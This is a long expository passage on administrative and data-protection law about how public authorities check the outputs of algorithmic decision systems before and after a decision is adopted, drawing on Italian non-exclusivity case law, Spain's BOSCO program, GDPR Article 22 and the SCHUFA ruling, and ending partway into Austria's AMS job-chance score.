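# Checking the results of algorithmic administrative procedures before and after a decision is adopted

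## What is checked in an algorithmic procedure, and at what moments

An administrative procedure is the series of steps by which a public authority reaches a decision about a person or a business, such as whether a family gets a benefit, where a teacher will work, or whether a driver pays a fine. In an algorithmic procedure, software carries out or shapes at least one of those steps, from gathering data to proposing or taking the decision. Authorities use software to settle thousands of similar cases quickly and on equal terms. Software gets some cases wrong, as officials do, and the authority remains answerable for the result, so it has to check the procedure. It can do so before it puts the system to use, while cases are still open, or after it has issued the decisions.

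What a check can find depends on the moment, but also on the kind of software and the kind of decision.

### The stages of a procedure

*Atti e procedimenti amministrativi digitali*, by the Italian administrative lawyers Cavallo Perin and Alberti, lists five stages of an administrative procedure: the opening, the investigation, the participation of the people affected, the decision, and a final stage that gives the decision effect. Participation overlaps with the investigation, so four stages are enough to show where software is used.

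A procedure opens when someone applies or when the authority starts a case on its own initiative. At this stage, software mostly handles identity and forms. *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) gives the example of SPID, Italy's public digital identity system, which lets an office confirm online who is submitting an application.

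During the investigation, the authority establishes the facts. Technical staff at ARERA, the Italian energy regulator, use visual analytics tools to explore large amounts of data, especially when they set tariffs, but they still draw the conclusions themselves.

At the decision stage, the authority settles the case. The best-known Italian example of an algorithm used at this stage is the software that the Ministry of Education used to place newly selected teachers and process transfer requests. It used the rules in force, the competition results and the available posts to draw up the rankings for assignments and transfers. Its poor results led to a long series of lawsuits.

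Finally, the decision takes effect, usually once the authority has notified the person concerned. Software can send these notifications, and in some cases it runs the whole procedure. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026), a comparative study of administrative law in Europe, the United States and China, describes speed-camera fines as one such case.

### Output and measure

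A system's *output* and an administrative *measure* look alike on a screen but differ in law. The output is what the system produces in a case, such as a score, flag, ranking, draft or proposed refusal. The measure is an authority's final administrative decision, which has legal effect. An official can overwrite an output, but undoing a measure requires withdrawing it, correcting it or having a court annul it.

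The Spanish program BOSCO checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, set out the steps in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The consumer applies to an electricity supplier, which enters the household's data into the program within five working days of receiving a complete application. Within another five working days, the supplier can read the result, which is a green flag if the applicant meets the requirements and a red flag if not. The supplier then tells the applicant the result and, if the flag is green, the date on which the discount starts. If the program cannot run the check, the supplier rejects the application and passes on the reason the program returned. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer services.

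The court held that BOSCO is not itself an administrative act, only a tool for verifying legal requirements. But it also found that suppliers merely look up the flag and have to follow it, and that the program gives a yes or a no without reasons. Although the output is formally separate from the decision, nobody has the power to correct a wrong flag before it affects the household. Civio, the foundation that sued for access to the source code, said it had found that widows were wrongly refused and that large families faced a consent requirement that was not in the rules. The case was about access, which the court granted, so these errors remain Civio's allegation.

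Ferrari Zumbini reports that lawyers disagree over whether an automatic rejection is a final decision, which the applicant can appeal at once, or only a step in the procedure that a human measure later takes up. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, takes the second view, arguing that an algorithm cannot end a procedure because the authority automates the exercise of its power without giving up its own role. This view seems more useful for designing checks because it leaves time for the authority to correct the result easily, though it does not guarantee that anyone will use that time.

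### Kinds of software and kinds of decision

Most of the programs mentioned so far are rule-based. Cavallo Perin and Alberti describe three steps in how these programs work. First, the designers pick out the facts that are relevant under the legal rule and turn them into inputs. Second, they write the conditions as "if … then" instructions. Third, the program processes a case and returns an output, which supplies the content of the measure. Because people set every step in advance, a checker can compare the instructions with the law, or work through a case by hand and compare the result with the program's output.

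That shortcut is not available with machine learning, because the system builds a model from data and nobody has written down the rule that links a given fact to a given result. Consob, the Italian financial markets authority, began a project to use machine-learning algorithms to identify a cluster of riskier listed companies and help staff choose which to examine. A checker has no list of "if … then" rules to compare with a statute, and so has to work backwards from the outputs, asking whether the companies with high scores were in fact the risky ones and whether the model treats similar companies alike. A checker can ask such questions about rule-based software too, but they matter much more for a learned model.

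Conventional programs can produce wrong results just as artificial intelligence can, because a fixed rule is predictable but someone may have coded it wrongly. Primerano points out that automated decision-making need not involve AI, and both the Italian teacher rankings and BOSCO relied on conventional programs.

Software also differs in how much of a decision it settles. It may support the decision by gathering and sorting information for an official to assess, or it may determine the decision's content, so that the output is the substance of the measure. Italy's Council of State drew this distinction in a 2025 judgment quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025). ARERA's tools support decisions, while BOSCO determines their content, whatever the ministry calls it. The practical test is probably whether the person who receives the output has the authority, information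 and time to reach a different result, so the same score could support a decision in one office and determine it in another.

Decisions can also be *bound* or *discretionary*. The law fixes the content of a bound decision once the facts are known, as when a household with an income under the limit is granted a subsidy. A discretionary decision leaves the authority a choice or a weighing of interests, as when a health service ranks patients on a waiting list by age, severity and other factors. Even a bound decision can be hard to check, although it has a right answer. Cavallo Perin and Alberti recall an old objection that hardly any power is wholly bound, since somebody must still establish what happened and interpret the rule in light of it. For example, the income limit does not settle whether a son who studies in another town belongs to the household. Discretionary decisions are harder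 to check, partly because designers may already have made some of the choices when they set the system's weights.

Neither distinction shows how much of the work a machine does, so Ferrari Zumbini adds another, between human, automated and hybrid decisions, and combines it with the distinction between bound and discretionary ones. A speeding fine is bound and automated. A social benefit that an official awards after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid, and may be discretionary. Some bound decisions are still entirely manual because money or training is lacking.

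### An invented city

In a hypothetical example used from here on, a city offers a rent subsidy and receives 10,000 applications. Rule-based software compares each household's data with the conditions in the city's regulation and proposes 7,000 grants and 3,000 refusals. An official then adopts the measures. The software is wrong in 2% of cases, or 200 applications. If the error rate is the same for grants and refusals, 140 of the proposed grants go to people who do not qualify, and 60 of the proposed refusals affect people who do.

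Of the 10,000 proposals, 9,800 are correct, but at the start the city does not know how many are wrong or which ones. Families wrongly refused money have good reason to complain, while those who wrongly receive it have little reason to and may not know about the mistake. If the city relied on complaints alone, it would hear about some of the 60 wrong refusals and almost none of the 140 wrong payments.

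### Three moments and two levels

*Prior control* takes place before the city puts the system to use, and covers design choices, testing and approval. *Midway control* takes place while procedures are open and before the city adopts the measure. Its last step is *output verification*, in which an official examines the output and confirms, changes or rejects it. *Subsequent control* starts after the measure is adopted, and covers internal review, correction, audit and court review.

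The literature does not always use these terms in the same way, and the differing uses of "ex post" can seriously mislead. Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes supervision *ex ante*, when people design, approve and test the algorithm; *in itinere*, when they monitor it and can intervene as it runs; and *ex post*, when they review its output before issuing the final decision. Many readers will take "ex post" to mean after the decision, as it does elsewhere in the same chapter, where she lists easy ways of contesting a decision among the "ex-post safeguards" for fully automated acts. Below, "output verification" means the review of an output before the decision is adopted, and "subsequent" means after the decision is adopted.

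In each kind of control, a checker can ask whether the result in one case is right or whether the system as a whole behaves as it should. The table shows both questions applied to the city.

| | The single case | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control | Staff run a test application with a known answer through the software | Lawyers and programmers compare the coded conditions with the regulation before the city approves the system |
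| Midway control | An official examines one proposed refusal before adopting it | The city watches refusal rates by group and by week, and stops the system if they look wrong |
| Subsequent control | A refused applicant asks for a review or goes to court | Auditors search the adopted measures for a pattern, and the city reopens the cases that fit it |

Checking the system as a whole can reveal faults that checks of individual cases miss. In the Dutch child benefits affair, an algorithm unfairly flagged thousands of people for fraud. According to Ferrari Zumbini, the fault became visible only when someone looked at the overall pattern, including the disproportionate effect on foreigners. In an individual file, each flag could pass for an ordinary suspicion. In Primerano's account, system-level checking also serves future cases, because the authority compares results with the standards it set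 beforehand and, where they fall short, revises the general rules and readjusts the parameters.

### One wrong refusal

In one of the 60 cases, the applicant earned €16,500 and also received €2,400 in back pay for work done the year before. The city's income limit is €18,000 a year, and the regulation excludes such back pay from the calculation. The programmers overlooked that clause, so the software adds the two sums, arrives at €18,900 and proposes a refusal.

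The city could have caught this before the first application came in. A lawyer comparing the coded conditions with the regulation would have noticed that the back-pay clause was missing. Testing would also have revealed the error, but only if someone had thought to include an applicant with back pay, because cases without back pay would all have come out right.

The applicant has the next chance to catch the error. If the city shows her the €18,900 figure while the case is open, she will probably recognise it as too high and can say why. She can do nothing yet if she sees only that her application is "in progress". Meanwhile, a staff member who monitors the whole system might notice an unusual number of refusals just above the limit, or more refusals than last year among people with the same wages.

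The proposed refusal then reaches the official, whose response depends largely on what the screen shows. The line "income €18,900, limit €18,000" is internally consistent and gives no reason for doubt. A pay slip beside it, with the back pay on a separate line, might. If the official sees only a red flag, as BOSCO's users do, they have nothing to verify, and confirming the output is a formality. Still, this is the last point at which the official can correct an error by changing a draft.

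Once the official adopts the refusal, it is a measure, and the applicant can ask the city to reconsider it or go to court. She has to act in time, find out what went wrong, and pay the full rent while she waits. If she wins, the city corrects only her case. An audit might find the error in her case without any effort on her part, but perhaps much later.

Suppose that all 60 wrong refusals have this cause, and that back pay pushes no other applicants over the limit. The error rate is then 100% for applicants in this position, although it is still 2% among all refusals.

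That is the main difference between an error repeated by software and one official's mistake. If 20 officials had shared out the applications and one had misread the clause, only about three of these 60 people would have lost their subsidy. Sooner or later someone would have compared two similar files and wondered why the outcomes differed. The software treats all 60 alike, so comparing similar cases doesn't reveal the error, and the consistency can even be mistaken for a sign of quality.

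Because the system repeats the same error, whoever finds the missing clause can have it added once for every future applicant and can search for the other 59 bad decisions, provided that the city has kept records of the data and rules behind each output. But that person must recognize the omission as a fault in the system. An official who corrects only the file on the desk leaves the other 59 decisions uncorrected.

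## The official's duty to confirm or reject the result in Italian law

In Italian law, software may prepare an administrative decision and even determine its content, but a human able to check, confirm or reject the result must be involved. Lawyers call this rule *non-exclusivity*. It grew out of lawsuits by schoolteachers. The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, stated it in December 2019, and legislators later copied it into a statute almost word for word. An official's obligations under the rule in a particular case are less settled.

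### The software that placed the teachers

Law 107 of 2015, which Italians call the *Buona Scuola* ("good school") reform, let the Ministry of Education carry out an extraordinary plan to hire teachers on permanent contracts. In phase B of the plan, the ministry filled ordinary and learning-support posts still vacant after the normal hiring round. In phase C, it filled extra posts for strengthening teaching and covering short absences. Teachers applied once for both phases.

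The statute set out how to match teachers to posts. Each teacher listed all the provinces of Italy in order of preference and, if qualified for learning support, also chose between support posts and ordinary ones. The ministry then had to go down the list and, within each province, try the preferred type of post first. A teacher whose list began with Bari and Brindisi would go to Brindisi only if Bari had nothing left. If the ministry takes candidates in ranking order, nobody should lose a post to a colleague lower in the same ranking. This is close to a pure bound decision and clearly suited to rule-based software.

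The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019) arose from an appeal by upper secondary teachers. They had asked for posts in upper secondary schools, but the ministry offered them lower secondary ones, in subject classes where they had never worked and in provinces far from home. A few weeks later, in phase C, colleagues with fewer points got permanent posts in their chosen subject and home province. The teachers complained that they could not find out how the algorithm worked, that the ministry gave no reasons for its decisions, and that no identifiable official had assessed individual situations.

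Some of this may have come from the plan rather than the code. The ministry dealt with these teachers in phase B, before it assigned the phase C posts, so even software with no errors could have sent them away and then given posts near their homes to people ranked below them. The teachers could not tell which explanation was right.

A national transfer round for 2016/17 brought more lawsuits. It sent teachers whom the ministry had hired in phase C to distant provinces even though the provinces they had listed had vacancies. After a court made the ministry hand over the source code, a teachers' union had computer engineers examine it. According to the regional news site Molise Tabloid, they found that the program was confused and redundant, used two programming languages, one of them antiquated, and handled its input data wrongly. The engineers were hardly neutral, since the union was a party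 to the dispute, but the ministry gave the judges no technical account of its own.

### The judgments in order

The first group of teachers lost in the Lazio regional administrative court in 2016 but won on appeal on 8 April 2019, in judgment 2270. The appeal judges ruled for the teachers, but they also wrote that the law should encourage software that leads directly to the final decision in standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. They reasoned that such software saves time on repetitive operations and rules out an official's negligence or bad faith. They even described the absence of human intervention in such sorting as a proper application of Article 97 of the Constitution, which requires sound administration.

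The judges placed the human contribution at the start of the process. People make the rule that an algorithm applies, so it remains an administrative rule even when expressed in mathematical form. The authority has to weigh the interests when it designs the tool, keep testing and updating it, and provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely. The judges accepted that a court might then be the first to assess in human terms what the machine had done. Their reasoning does not require an official to look at an output before the ministry adopts it, although the teachers had complained that this step was missing. The ministry lost because nobody could understand how it had allocated the posts and because the results appeared to conflict with the order of preferences in the statute. The court treated the first defect as sufficient in itself.

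During the appeal, in August 2017, the court ordered the ministry to reconsider these teachers' placements without relying on automated processing. Officials at the regional school office reviewed the teachers' profiles, requests and ranking and found them suitable places. The office issued the corrected assignments in August 2018, nearly three years after the original offers. The judges took this as indirect confirmation that the first results were wrong. But vacancies may have changed in the meantime, so the new assignments don't prove that the right posts were free in 2015.

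The Lazio court was stricter. In a 2018 case about the transfers, it had already held that the ministry had replaced administrative activity with an unknown algorithm, when computers may serve only as instruments of that activity. In judgment 6606 of 27 May 2019, it stressed the right to a defence, because without reasons neither the person affected nor the judge can follow how the authority reached its result. The law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2019) published this judgment with a note that judgment 2270 seemed partly to conflict with it. In judgment 10964 of September 2019, the court again rejected automation, holding that an algorithm, even one with preset rules, could never provide the guarantees of Law 241 of 1990, the general statute on administrative procedure.

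The Council of State issued judgment 2270 in April, before the regional judges' September ruling. *Italy*, a country report on automated decisions by Galetta and D'Ancona, reverses this order, presenting the September ruling as the first stage of the case law and judgment 2270 as the more recent view. The regional judges had the April judgment available and refused to follow it, which they could do because their cases involved different parties and events. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote them asking whether the size and complexity of a procedure can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases as an ordinary investigation does. The judges' objection had some substance, because judgment 2270 had answered a complaint about secrecy, and even a fully transparent procedure can have nobody in it who would notice that a case does not fit the rule.

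The Council of State still accepted some uses of automation, and in October 2019 another of its sections upheld the automated marking of answer sheets in public competitions. Galetta and D'Ancona report that it did so because such marking leaves no room for judgement and automation protects the candidates' anonymity.

The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) came from the section that had decided judgment 2270 and concerned the ministry's appeal against the 2018 Lazio ruling on the transfers. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own directives. The judges repeated that the law should encourage automation, and set two minimum guarantees for any algorithm used in public decision-making. People must be able to know the model and its criteria in full beforehand. The decision must also be attributable to the body that holds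 the power to make it, and that body must be able to verify the logic and lawfulness of the result.

The judges drew three principles from European law: knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination. They based non-exclusivity on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. They wrote that the decision process must include a human contribution "capable of checking, validating or refuting" the automatic decision.

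The ministry lost again. The judges mainly criticised it for assuming that whatever the algorithm did was lawful, when it had to prove this and explain it in technical terms. In the April case the teachers had shown particular breaches of the law, whereas here the lack of transparency undermined the method as a whole. The court also found it unreasonable to keep learning-support teachers from applying for ordinary posts, but this restriction came from the ministry's rules, not the software. The fact that no official had checked the transfers had little to do with the outcome, so the sentence on human control did not decide the case, despite its later influence.

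Judgment 881 of 4 February 2020 repeated the principle in the same words. Commentators differ over which ruling first allowed software in discretionary decisions. Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, cites judgment 881 for the statement that there are no reasons of principle to confine algorithms to bound decisions. Primerano credits judgment 8472 and treats 881 as a significant further step. The statement Botti quotes already appears in paragraph 11 of judgment 8472, so the change dates from December 2019. In April the judges had limited their approval to procedures without discretion, although they had also said that the authority must exercise its discretion when the program is designed, because the program cannot. They dropped that limit in December.

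### From legal power to verification

The argument in judgment 8472 has three premises. The first is legality, which means that only the body given a power by statute, such as a ministry or a city's housing office, may exercise it. The second is attribution, which means that the final decision must belong to that body, so that people know who answers for it and the ordinary rules on liability can work. The judges quoted a 2017 European Parliament resolution, which warned that traditional rules might fail to identify who must pay when an autonomous robot causes harm. The third premise is that a body can answer for a result only if it can verify that the result is logical and lawful. Somebody inside the authority must therefore be able to verify it.

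The argument is weak in the step from its second premise to its third. Italian law already treats an official's acts as acts of the authority, and it could do the same with software that the authority has chosen and set up. The ministry came close to arguing this in its defence, as did the court in judgment 2270. If attribution were the only concern, an authority could declare that it accepted responsibility for everything the program produced, and pay for the mistakes.

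A person can be responsible for a document without having checked it. Stefano Rossa describes an example in a chapter of de Belvis's collection *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale* (2026). In October 2025 the administrative court in Milan dealt with a school student's challenge to being held back a year. The student's lawyer had cited precedents that were in fact about town planning, building amnesties, reception centres and public employees' pay. The lawyer admitted having found them with an AI search tool and had evidently not checked them. The judges said that a lawyer who signs a pleading is responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it, and also has a separate burden to check what the tool returned.

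So the third premise needs support from the first. A body that cannot tell whether a result is lawful is just passing it on, much as the Spanish electricity suppliers pass on BOSCO's red and green flags, and is not really exercising the power the statute gave it. That seems a better reason for verification than the need to find somebody to sue, and it fits the judges' insistence on checking both logic and lawfulness.

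Primerano quotes a more practical argument from the administrative lawyer Previti, that even a summary check of a proposed decision helps to identify the person responsible if the act proves unlawful. This is true but justifies little, because an authority could identify someone responsible by putting a name on every file. The named official would then be blamed for errors that they had no realistic chance of seeing.

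### Every case, or the ability to check

Most of the wording in judgment 8472 concerns the ability to check a decision and does not create a duty to open each file. The competent body "must be able" to carry out the verification, there must be a centre of responsibility "able to verify" the decision, and the human contribution must be "capable" of refuting it. The closing paragraphs do not create such a duty either. In them, the judges describe the software's operation as dependent on human action to set it up or control it, and they allow this action to come before, during or after the processing.

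Other passages support individual checks. The judges say that verification of the results must be guaranteed, which is a stronger requirement than that it be possible. They equate non-exclusivity with the "human in the loop" model, which they define as one where the machine must interact with a human to produce its result. They also derive the principle from an individual's right not to be subject to a purely automatic decision. That right would give a teacher little protection if it were enough that an official could have checked her transfer, even though none did.

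The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the court's encouragement of procedures that lead "directly" to the final decision, because software does not lead directly to a decision if an official must examine every output. The court also counted the exclusion of careless or dishonest officials among the advantages of automation, and that advantage shrinks if an official reviews and may alter every result. This second point counts against the strict reading even if the judges meant by "directly" only that software may do all the preparatory work.

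In December the judges repeated much of the April judgment's passage in praise of automation, including the word "directly". They left out the sentence that presented the absence of human intervention as a proper application of the Constitution, and the remark that the first human assessment of the case might come from a court. They did not explain the omissions. They seem to have wanted to keep the efficiency argument while dropping the idea that nobody in the authority needs to be involved.

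The most defensible reading is probably an intermediate one, under which every output must have an official with the means and power to reject it, and the authority must actually verify some results. The judges did not say how many. In the invented city, an official who spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 rent-subsidy proposals would need more than 800 hours. Under the loosest reading, the same official would not have to open any of them. The 60 wrong refusals would then go out without breaching non-exclusivity, although each would still be unlawful because the applicant qualified for the money.

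Botti describes a more demanding individual check, in which the responsible official must verify the system's findings or draft, correct or radically change them if necessary, and account for this in the reasons for the decision. But the official should not repeat the whole investigation, since the software would then make the procedure slower. In judgment 4297 of 2023, the Council of State likewise spoke of verifying that the tool had worked correctly and in line with the rules. Botti's limit is sensible, but it leaves open how the official would find errors that show up only when somebody repeats part of the investigation.

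### How the principle became statute

Non-exclusivity first entered legislation through public procurement. Under Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code (Legislative Decree 36 of 2023), contracting authorities must automate their activities where possible, and may use artificial intelligence to do so. The article sets out the three principles from the case law. For non-exclusivity, it repeats the court's requirement of a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. Authorities must also take measures to correct the factors that make data inaccurate and to keep the risk of errors low, and they must publish a list of the technology they use.

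The text covers both rule-based software and machine learning because it refers to decisions "by means of automation". It applies directly only to public contracts, though some scholars argue for extending its principles to all administrative decisions. It is ambiguous in the same way as its source, because legislators copied the phrase "capable of" without saying how often anyone must use the capability.

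Galetta and D'Ancona suggest a practical interpretation of this duty, in which each authority should have an internal algorithm manager who can explain the system to the competing businesses. They reason that an official who can explain the decision can also reasonably confirm or reject it. This works as a minimum test, since someone who cannot explain a result cannot defend or overturn it, but it is not enough. An official in the invented city could explain the income limit correctly and still not know that the figure on the screen wrongly included back pay.

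Parliament went further with Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI only to support administrative decision-making. A person keeps the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for any measure or procedure that involved AI. Authorities must also let people know how the AI works and keep its use traceable.

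Article 14 differs from the judges' formula in two ways. First, the Council of State wanted to be able to attribute the decision to a public body, while Article 14 places responsibility on a person. Second, the judges had accepted that software could produce the final decision provided that a human could refute it, whereas the statute confines AI to a supporting role. If AI can only support the decision, a person has to make it, presumably in each procedure. On that reading, an authority can no longer let an AI system's output become the final decision simply because nobody has objected. But the article does not require the person to examine anything before deciding, so an official who approves 300 refusals in one click has formally exercised their decision-making power in each case.

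Article 15 of the same law is more specific about judges, reserving to them every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. A judge therefore may not leave the weighing of evidence to a machine. Article 14 contains no such list for officials, who may apparently accept a system's findings of fact as long as they make the final decision.

It is also uncertain which software Article 14 covers. The law takes its definition of an AI system from the EU's AI Act, which describes a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. In judgment 7891 of 2021, which Rossa quotes, the Council of State distinguished ordinary algorithms, which apply preset rules, from artificial intelligence, which keeps working out new criteria from data. In judgment 4929 of June 2025, it described AI systems as ranging "from algorithms" to machine learning, and restated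 the three principles for all of them. If the narrower view of AI prevails, Article 14 does not apply to programs like the one that placed the teachers, and the official's duty would rest on case law alone, except in procurement. Rule-based software would then be subject to the looser standard of judgment 8472, while machine learning would be subject to the stricter one of Article 14. There is no sign that anybody planned this division, though it might be reasonable, since machine learning is harder to check in advance.

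The Lazio court, once the most hostile to automation, now applies the same framework. According to Primerano, it held in judgment 1895 of 2 February 2026 that using algorithms is a form of digital administrative action, but that an authority may not delegate its decision-making power completely to an automated system, particularly where the procedure involves evaluation or discretion. The word "particularly" leaves some room for complete delegation of bound decisions.

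Paying for training is another difficulty, because officials who don't understand a system can sign for its results but can do little to verify them. Galetta's *Informe nacional de Italia* examined the bill shortly before Parliament passed it. Article 14 required authorities to adopt technical, organisational and training measures for the responsible use of AI with the staff and funds they already had. Galetta objects that this takes resources from their other tasks. The government pointed to free online training, which it had paid for partly with money from the national recovery plan, but Galetta doubts that this can continue once that money runs out.

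### A reservation of humanity

Some scholars see non-exclusivity as part of a broader principle, a "reservation of humanity" (*riserva di umanità*), under which certain public functions belong to human beings. Galetta traces the idea to the Spanish lawyer Ponce Solé, who proposed it in 2019, and to a 2023 book by the Italian scholar Gallone. Gallone treats it as a general principle of administrative law that binds authorities immediately, without the need for a statute. He derives it from the central place of the person in the legal order. The principle allows authorities to use machines and to digitise work that people used to do, but it forbids excessive or absolute digitalisation, so that some minimum of human involvement always remains.

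Galetta concludes from the new legislation that Italian law does not allow fully automated administrative activity, whether the decision is bound or discretionary. Authorities may use automated tools for both kinds of decision, but only under human supervision.

Current practice does not fit easily with this duty. D'Ancona, who wrote the part of the joint report on legal requirements, describes the approach in judgment 2270 as a clear acceptance of purely automatic decisions where there is no discretion. He also lists procedures that run this way. For instance, when someone declares a new business activity, the municipal one-stop shop checks that the declaration is complete and issues the receipt automatically. Galetta could answer that the receipt is not a decision, because the business needs no prior permission. That answer is less convincing for traffic fines and the automated marking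 of answer sheets, because the driver has to pay the fine and the marking may cause a candidate to fail.

There is a case for leaving bound decisions to software, because when the facts are certain and the law permits only one answer, an official can add only delay or mistakes, and may treat identical applicants differently. However, the facts are often less certain than they look, and a rule may produce an absurd result in a case its designers never imagined. Judgment 2270 required designers to foresee even the most improbable cases. Nobody can do that completely, so an official with the power to depart from the output is a safeguard against the cases they missed. This supports a human role in bound decisions too, but mainly where somebody has a reason to suspect that the case is unusual, so it does not show that an official must approve every speeding fine.

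Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as human involvement. If designing the rule is enough, the software that Galetta's thesis excludes already satisfies a reservation of humanity, because people wrote every condition in it. Gallone's minimum would then require little more than judgment 2270 did. If a human must intervene after the output, the principle adds a substantive requirement, but it needs to specify what that person should do. Primerano accepts that a human must remain responsible, but expects that decision-makers will in practice tend to follow the algorithm because automated systems carry authority. He therefore puts more weight on open debate and transparency at the design stage.

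Rossa identifies the reservation of humanity with non-exclusivity and compares the official to a rugby referee, who can ask a video official whether a player grounded the ball but still makes the decision. The comparison makes the official's position look stronger than it is. A referee has usually watched the play and asks for help with a specific doubt, whereas an official who receives a proposed refusal has often seen only what the system displays about the case and must work out what is doubtful before resolving it.

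Rossa recognises that an official can take responsibility for a result only after reconstructing the reasoning behind it, but that with some machine-learning systems not even the programmer knows exactly how the model reached its output. He concludes that non-exclusivity has to operate together with transparency and non-discrimination. It seems to follow that an authority must not let a system determine its decisions, however accurate the system is on average, if the authority cannot give its officials the means to reject the results.

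## When human involvement counts in law

An official can sign a refusal without reading it, or read it carefully and have no power to change it. Either way, the applicant is no better off than if the software had decided alone. The Italian rule of non-exclusivity does little to help determine whether human involvement made any difference. The rule rests on Article 22 of the GDPR, and courts and regulators in other countries have had to define more precisely when that article stops applying.

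Human involvement in a decision is real if the result depends on an official's own assessment of the case. If the official would have followed the algorithm's output whatever the file contained, the decision is in effect automated. The difference is hard to see from outside, because an official who worked through the file and agreed with the output leaves the same record of approval as one who approved it without assessing the case. Courts and regulators therefore rely on indirect signs, and they disagree about which signs are enough.

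### Article 22, element by element

Under Article 22(1), people have a right to be spared decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation, from personal data. Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that it is a prohibition in principle. An authority can therefore breach it even if nobody complains.

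The GDPR does not define a "decision", but its preamble gives the examples of an automatic refusal of an online credit application and of online recruitment without human intervention. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, includes even the simple if-then choices of a cash machine or billing program, because the prohibition depends on the absence of a human and not on the software's complexity. On that view, the prohibition covers rule-based software like that of the invented city as well as machine learning. Helbing excludes mere recommendations, which is harder to reconcile with SCHUFA, since a credit score is formally only a recommendation to a bank.

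Most of the difficulty with Article 22 comes from the word "solely". Read literally, it would let an authority avoid the article by having someone press a key before each refusal is sent.

The requirement of legal or similarly significant effects is usually easy to meet in public administration. Refusing a rent subsidy has a legal effect. Placing someone in a group with less access to training may have no legal effect, but it can still affect that person significantly.

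A solely automated decision is still allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Public authorities mostly have to rely on authorisation by law, because a subsidy is not a contract and a family that needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Further limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

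Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Its wording covers only the contract and consent exceptions, which would leave out most of what authorities do. The CJEU has held, however, that a law authorising automated decisions must itself provide at least these three rights. Such a law must also require appropriate statistical methods, the correction of inaccuracies and measures against discrimination.

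Human intervention in this sense comes after software has lawfully taken a decision, and it does not turn the original decision into a human one. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review that determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and human review that serves as a safeguard the law requires. A city that automatically refuses 3,000 families and offers a human review on request provides the safeguard but still needs a law that authorises the automation. The right to contest a decision is also of little use to someone who does not know what to contest. Mike (2026), a legal scholar in Budapest, concludes that technical explanations of a system are legally necessary for this reason but insufficient without genuine human oversight and other institutional safeguards.

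### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. It assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as those groups did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

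The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

They reached this result by treating the score, not the loan refusal, as the "decision". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, so the "solely automated" condition was met without any inquiry into what the bank's staff did. The bank's response was relevant only to the effects of the score. The German court had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself affected OQ significantly.

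The judges' main reason was the risk of circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

That reason is weaker where one authority both runs the software and issues the measure, because it can be asked for everything. SCHUFA still seems to apply to such an authority, because the applicant is just as exposed to the score whether one organisation does the work or two share it. Otherwise, an authority could avoid Article 22 by dividing a procedure between two of its own offices.

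It is less clear how the ruling applies to officials who nearly always accept an output. The court gave no percentage, and "almost all cases" described only what happened after a low score. For the invented city, the relevant figure is therefore how often officials accept proposed refusals. Suppose they accept 2,940 of 3,000, or 98%. Since 60 of the 3,000 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would also accept 2,940. An official who overturned 60 at random would have the same acceptance rate but would catch, on average, only about one of the wrong ones.

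In SCHUFA, "draws on" is better understood as "relies on". An official who works out a household's income from the pay slips and arrives at the same figure as the software has not relied on it. On a strict reading, even this official draws strongly on the output, since a proposed refusal nearly always becomes a refusal. Human review would then count for less in law as the software became more accurate, which is an odd result. One way to test for reliance is to give officials the same file with the opposite output and see whether their answer changes.

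If officials rely on the output, adding a signature does not count as human involvement. The output itself is the prohibited automated decision, so the authority needs a law that permits it. The people affected are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

### Austria's job-chance score

The Austrian employment service, AMS, had been developing such an output since 2016. Its assistance system, AMAS, used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a job seeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career. AMAS placed people in groups with high, medium or low chances, and AMS planned to give most support to the middle group. According to PPC Land's trade press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR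 Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training.

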